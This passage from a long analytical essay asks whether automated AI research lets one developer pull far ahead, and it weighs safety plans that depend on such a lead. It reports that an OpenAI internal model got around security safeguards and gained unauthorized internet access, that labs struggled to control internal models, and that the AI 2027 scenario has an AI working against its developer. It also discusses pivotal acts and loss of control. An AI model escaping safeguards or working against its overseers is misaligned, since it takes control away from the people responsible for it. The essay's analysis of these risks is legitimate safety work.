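So the calibration already assumes much of the answer to whether automated AI research would widen a lead. The share could be close to zero if rivals can use the leader's models or hire its staff, and well above a quarter if the leader keeps everything private.

RAND's use of the result also has a problem. A leader whose technology improves 0.53 a year faster than its rival's adds 0.53 to the gap every year, however large the gap is. In the equation, λx multiplies the gap, so a larger gap grows faster. The two growth rates are equal only when the gap is 1. Starting from a gap of 0.5, adding 0.53 a year gives the leader a 23-fold advantage after five years. If the gap instead grows at an annual rate of 0.53 times its current size, the advantage is more than 1,000-fold. The second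 version could be right if a better AI researcher keeps increasing the leader's relative speed, but a single four-fold speed-up does not establish that.

### The simulations and what they depend on

RAND ran thousands of 20-year simulations with randomly chosen values. The two economies converged in about 20 percent of them. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of its head start and how quickly investment responded. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised that share from 46 to 62 percent but hardly changed how many runs converged. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that a lead is safe because it is short.

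Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average, far longer than the months in *AI 2027*. Nearly all of the remaining 4 percent depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

RAND also tested what would happen if the follower intervened once the leader's income was five times its own. The interventions were "denial", which restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and technology, and "containment", which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

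| Intervention | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Interventions worked poorly against self-reinforcing technology because they mostly slowed the use of AI and did not remove the source of its growth. Acting earlier helped. When it came early, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time. The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

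These shares are not probabilities that a lead will widen, because most of the growing leads follow directly from the range RAND chose for λx. It drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. RAND acknowledges in a footnote that any positive value automatically meets the condition for a growing gap. Among the runs with a negative λx, a little over half converged.

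The share of runs that converge depends on the range chosen. If only 5 percent of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the upper limit of the range would be about 0.1 and only a quarter of the draws would be positive. If the negative draws behaved as they did in RAND's runs, about 40 percent of all runs would then converge, twice as many as RAND found. RAND notes in another footnote that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size.

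RAND says it is mapping possible outcomes, not forecasting, and its model is useful for that. The model shows that a lead can reinforce itself through ordinary investment as well as through an intelligence explosion, and that each calls for a different response. It can't predict which outcome to expect, because nobody has measured the values that the outcome depends on.

### Conditions for a widening lead

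Developers could measure most of these numbers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report some of the data. A lead would be likely to widen a great deal if most of the following were true:

- **Returns to research stay above 1 when compute is fixed.** Estimating this requires knowing how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
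- **Small experiments still predict what works at full scale.** Otherwise the number of chips limits how much automated researchers can achieve.
- **The leader's software doubles several times within its rivals' lag.** A three-month lag matters far more if software doubles every two weeks than if it doubles every six months.
- **The leader uses its best models for months before selling them.** The relevant figure is the time from first internal use to release, compared with how long rivals need to build a similar model themselves.
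- **Rivals' lag in months does not shrink as research speeds up.** If it shrinks in proportion, the leader's gains are spreading about as fast as it makes them.

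## Whether the leading developers are already pulling away

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of the measurements that had been missing from the argument about automated AI research. AI now clearly speeds up research at both companies. But if every developer speeds up by the same factor, nobody's lead in months changes, so most of these figures are weak evidence that one company is pulling away.

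### How much research AI agents do

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users used $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

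Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give agents. Even if such tasks made up all research work, and agents did their 46 percent instantly, research would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses several measures, all different from OpenAI's. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

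Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The result is impressive, but this task has a clear score, unlike choosing what to work on.

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time, which suggests that Claude was getting better at spotting mistakes. Claude was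 not yet a better researcher than the people it worked with, because at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Newer models may help leading developers pull away by making their AI research more efficient. *TasteVal* (October 2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a rival relying on models three months older would need twice as much computing power to learn the same amount. But Opus 5.5 is on sale, so a rival that can get access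 to it doesn't have to rely on its own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both get a lot of research out of AI, but their figures can't show which gets more. Neither company's report covers Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used confidential data to try to measure the effect on a whole company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further one.

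The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and concluded that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 = 1.74). This put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters all now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

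If only Anthropic had a 1.7-fold speed-up, it would make as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in 20.4 months at the old rate. Its lead over a rival without AI would grow by 8.4 months, but every serious rival uses AI. The update forecasts that automation will arrive sooner than it previously did. It does not settle how many companies will have automation at about the same time.

The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. nostalgebraist (2024), in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the faster progress Epoch AI found from 2024 onwards came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's chart is also consistent with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced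 its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI already had, and automated research contributed much less than METR thinks. Anthropic would still be improving faster than OpenAI now, because it was slightly faster before either sped up. A difference of that size could put one company ahead for a while, but it is far smaller than the runaway lead in the old forecasts.

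Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading developers are already pulling away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers," so Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that its rivals don't.

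Those things are probably methods, because Anthropic's final training runs are not especially large. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A rival that learned the methods could have enough computing power to use them, although finding them took far more than the final runs did.

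### What pretraining loss measures

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text before that further training, and a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the pretraining loss is the average of these. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80, 50 and 20 percent, their losses would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the average would be 0.84.

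In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, although publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI had measured all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

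GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, so the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40 to 47 percent. An unreleased model from November reached a loss of 0.732. The improvement from Astra to that model would have taken 16 months at the old rate, but takes a little over two months at the new one.

AI may not be the main cause of the steep fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in much the same way. This account fits the flat stretch before the fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If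 gw is right, a steep fall can come from a company catching up on progress it had missed. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

The general capability indices did not speed up nearly as much as the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

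### Why one company's loss cannot show a lead

OpenAI's record covers only its own models, so a steep fall in loss could mean that OpenAI is gaining on its rivals, keeping pace with them or falling behind. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for Claude on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Fable 5.2, the best released model, has a loss of 0.237, against Astra's 0.761. The two figures can't be compared because the companies test on different text, so the large gap is not evidence that Anthropic is ahead.

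They may also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but also scored higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI (149 against 137).

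Changes in how fast each company's loss falls are easier to compare than the losses themselves. Between March 2023 and April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. If its unreleased models are counted, it then fell at about 0.043 a year until November, roughly twice as fast. The speed-up is smaller for released models alone. OpenAI's speed-up was larger, but its loss had barely been falling before, and its best public model still scores slightly below Anthropic's.

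### Models that outsiders cannot use

Kaplan also published capability scores for three unreleased models, the last of which is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

| Model | Available to the public | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | No | 175.8 |
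| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | No | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | No | 186.3 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | No | Unknown to Anthropic |

The two public models are 3 points apart. Anthropic's best internal model is almost 10 points above Astra, but OpenAI's internal model might close most or all of that gap. Anthropic also tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, which favours Claude.

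Anthropic already had a model better than Fable 5.2 in September, and its latest internal model is 6.9 points better. According to dprkay, METR's trend line for Anthropic rises by 29 points a year. At that rate, the models available to the public are nearly three months behind those the company's own researchers use.

That delay may grow. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Most of the 25 AI researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger expected companies to keep more of their advanced research systems to themselves.

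Public lags don't include the time developers hold finished models back before release, as was the case with GPT-4. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the leader released a matching model. If the leader had held its model back for 60 days and Moonshot had held Kimi back for 10, the true lag was 114 days. If Moonshot had instead held Kimi back for 90 days, the true lag was 34 days.

Followers may delay releasing a model because they need time for safety tests, lack the chips to serve many customers, or want to use it for their own research before competitors can. But an open-weight developer gets most of its attention by being close to the frontier, and it loses that attention if it waits until the leader's next release. Leaders probably hold models back longer than followers do, so figures based on public releases probably understate how far behind the followers are.

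### Signs that would show a growing gap

AI progress has sped up, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has clearly pulled away from the other. Anthropic is slightly ahead among publicly released models and may be improving faster. But 机器之心 reports that it plans to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At a rate of 29 points a year, that delay would set it back by more than the 3 points separating Fable 5.2 from Astra.

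For developers further back, the gap in capability has probably grown even where the lag in time has not. At the rate Epoch AI measured earlier, a three-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 29 points a year, the same lag now means a gap of about 7 points, if the two versions of the index are roughly comparable.

The best evidence of a real divergence would come from inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. If the same evaluators tested both companies' internal models every few months, they could see directly whether the gap was growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the evaluators would need harder tests. The companies could also calculate their models'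 losses on the same new text, per character instead of per token.

METR could repeat its Anthropic study at OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. Suppose two companies start level, then one progresses at twice the old rate and the other at 1.5 times. After a year, the faster one has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the slower one 18. The slower one needs four more months to reach the faster one's current level. If this lag kept growing for several years, it would be strong evidence for the widening argument.

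Outsiders can track how long rivals take to match each leading model. American rivals have mostly needed a few months, so if several models in a row went unmatched for a year, that would be strong evidence of a widening lead. Another sign would be a company that kept its best model private for six months or more and still sold a better product than anyone else, because its rivals would have to be at least that far behind.

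## Safety plans that need a leader with time to spare

Several well-known safety plans rely on a developer having a clear enough lead to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, work on safety and still finish first. Most of these plans need a smaller lead than world domination would, but the leader must be willing to use it to slow down, and a two-month lead allows a delay of only two months.

### Why a close race lowers safety

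Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works properly with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

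In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, and the chance rises to 90 percent.

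Teams can choose more safety when they are less hostile to each other. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.1. The rival has no reason to do this, because letting the leader win is worth 0.1 to it (0.2 × 0.5).

The model's formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. The table assumes an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 4, so skill matters more than cutting corners.

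| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

In this example, risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. AI developers today know a lot about one another's released models and little about the unreleased ones, which puts them somewhere between the bottom two rows. The percentages mean little, because teams in the model choose their safety level only once, every precaution slows them down, and the model has no equivalent of a lead measured in months.

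Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can reach the frontier. If a team needed six months to build and test a way of controlling its AI, and could start only once the AI was otherwise finished, it might lose the lead in a close race to a less careful team. It might also lose the lead if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

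Bostrom still favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and accepted that open development makes it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. His argument that openness can remove the option of pausing seems right but incomplete. The race has stayed close even though the leading American companies now publish much less, so secrecy may not be enough to restore that option.

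### One action that stops everyone else

Bostrom also suggested that the frontrunner could use its lead for something more permanent, bringing about a singleton that would prevent anyone from launching a less safe AI.

Yudkowsky calls his more drastic version a "pivotal act". The first team to build a sufficiently powerful AI would use it for one task that stops every other team from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, which he offers as an illustration of the scale required, not as a proposal.

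This plan might need only a short lead, because rivals stop mattering once the AI has done its task. But the AI would need the power to override governments that have armies, which comes close to a decisive strategic advantage. Its makers would also have to trust it with that power after only a few months of safety work. And if rivals learned of the plan, they would have good reason to speed up or attack first.

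### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

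The promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside and help a competitor could create a lead where none existed. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were level and everyone else was six months behind. If OpenAI stepped aside, Anthropic would have six months to spend on safety. But if Google were level with them too, Anthropic would gain no time unless Google also stepped aside. The charter doesn't cover a tie, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor deserved its help.

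It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists it, along with the rest of the charter, as surviving OpenAI's restructuring, and the charter was still on the company's website in August 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's newer statement of principles, does not include it. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than the omission supports.

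In its new principles, OpenAI does expect periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it continues. This is a much weaker commitment, since it has no trigger and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. That April, according to Euronews, Altman also wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with helping one project win.

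If the forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 are right, more than one of OpenAI's rivals may already meet the two-year condition, and OpenAI is still competing with all of them.

### Spending a national lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of it for safety. American developers might need to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. With a two-year lead, they could delay by six months and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, Aschenbrenner thought, they would have no margin and would almost certainly race.

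Aschenbrenner called an early safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. He wanted the United States to win the race and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

A six-month delay would use up nearly all of the average American lead over China. The American companies would also have to delay together, because none of them is six months ahead of the others.

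In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, government force keeps the leading developer ahead while it works on safety. OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. Its overseers vote to slow down, shut that AI off and go back to an older one. They bring in outside researchers and build new models that reason in English that people can read. China is only a few months behind, so the president makes the other leading American developers give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company then builds a superintelligence it can control, and the United States makes a deal with China.

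The scenario does not present this ending as a recommendation. In the story, a lead of a few months is enough only because the government ends the race inside the United States and the new safety methods work almost immediately.

### How much safety work fits into a few months

Slowing down gains a developer no more time for safety than stopping does. With a six-month lead, it could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, and either way it would gain six months before its rival caught up. It could gain more if the rival also slowed down, which might happen if the rival depended on copying the leader's products. In a close field, however, the rival could copy another developer.

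The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Anthropic doesn't know how good OpenAI's best internal model is, so it can't tell whether it has three months to spend on safety work or none.

Most estimates of the time needed for safety work are longer than any current lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas today's models are far more informative.

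In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that getting the risk very low would take many years. On either estimate, a lead of two to six months would be too short.

The best reply is that a lead of months may be enough if AI does the safety research. If that research went 25 times faster, the speed-up forecast for *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher, about six years of human work could be done in three months. But if people still had to do a fifth of the work at their usual speed, three months would yield at most 15 months of work, however fast the AI was.

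Developers would also have to trust an AI to help decide whether AIs like it are safe. They could easily check some of its work, such as a program that catches a known kind of cheating, but an argument that a smarter successor will stay honest would be much harder to check. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and, even taking them into account, doesn't expect high confidence within a year or two. AI will probably make a short lead more valuable, but nobody has shown that it can make three months enough.

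### Whether a leader would give up first place

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay in the morning. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

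Amodei also wrote that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

Both companies have since done so to some extent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more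 capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the pretraining delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods look more useful:

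| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. The estimated effect of the longer waiting period depends on the generous assumption that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

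One commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the pause for later stages of training. Another replied that someone would expose such a deception. Independent evaluators working inside the company could help settle the question.

Another commenter explained why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. If things had an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moved quickly and won, and a 60 percent chance if someone else won, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. But a delay that raised the chance under Anthropic to 90 percent would be worthwhile as long as the risk of losing first place was below one in three. Unfortunately, every company can do this calculation and assume that it is the careful one.

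Amodei doesn't want Anthropic to stop developing AI alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively, which weakens the safety case for staying in front.

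Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, which shows that a leader will give up some time without a law requiring it. Because the delays came within a few months of each other, neither company sacrificed much of its position, so they don't show that a leader would give up first place.

### Agreements between companies

In a close field, rivals could slow down together and keep their relative positions. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but notes that some forms of cooperation are legally difficult without government support. In a 30 November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

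Companies would need to know that their competitors were keeping to such an agreement. Amodei would place outside evaluators in each company to check, much as regulators place supervisors in some banks, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could check, for example, whether a company was observing a waiting period, which nobody could tell from its public releases. An agreement among American companies would still leave Chinese developers free to catch up.

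### Why racing for a lead may defeat its purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing China to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a government that expects to lose has good reason to attack its rival's data centres before the rival succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. If the winner then loses control of its AI, that AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if the winner keeps control, whoever runs the AI may have too much power for democracy to survive.

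Plans that use a long lead to make time for safety work have a serious problem, because the lead also gives the rival a stronger motive to attack before it is too late. A country that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack, so a close race is safer in that respect, but it leaves little time for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose a government gives a value of 4 to both sides holding back, 3 to racing alone, 1 to both sides racing, and 0 to holding back alone. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

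Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is, in effect, that winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make winning alone worth less. Their argument is strongest if AI suddenly produces an overwhelming weapon. They accept that if military capability improves gradually, other countries could probably keep up. That would weaken both the reason to race and the reason to attack.

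They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. That expectation looks doubtful in 2026, because the most capable models come from companies that also sell AI to the public and can use the same chips for dangerous research as for serving customers. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre, but they would need access to records inside it to tell what it was being used for.

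### A ten-year delay

The most ambitious recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The delay would allow the many years of safety work that Lifland thinks necessary, without requiring any company to have a lead over its rivals.

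Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the two countries to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing and try to slow China down. This fallback, Plan B, again depends on an American lead, though the United States could try to lengthen it, for instance with tighter chip controls.

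A reader of the announcement doubted that the plan was politically realistic, because it seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and competition with China as one problem, and most politicians treat them separately. The reader also thought that a government frightened enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies instead. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build trust but doesn't slow either country down.
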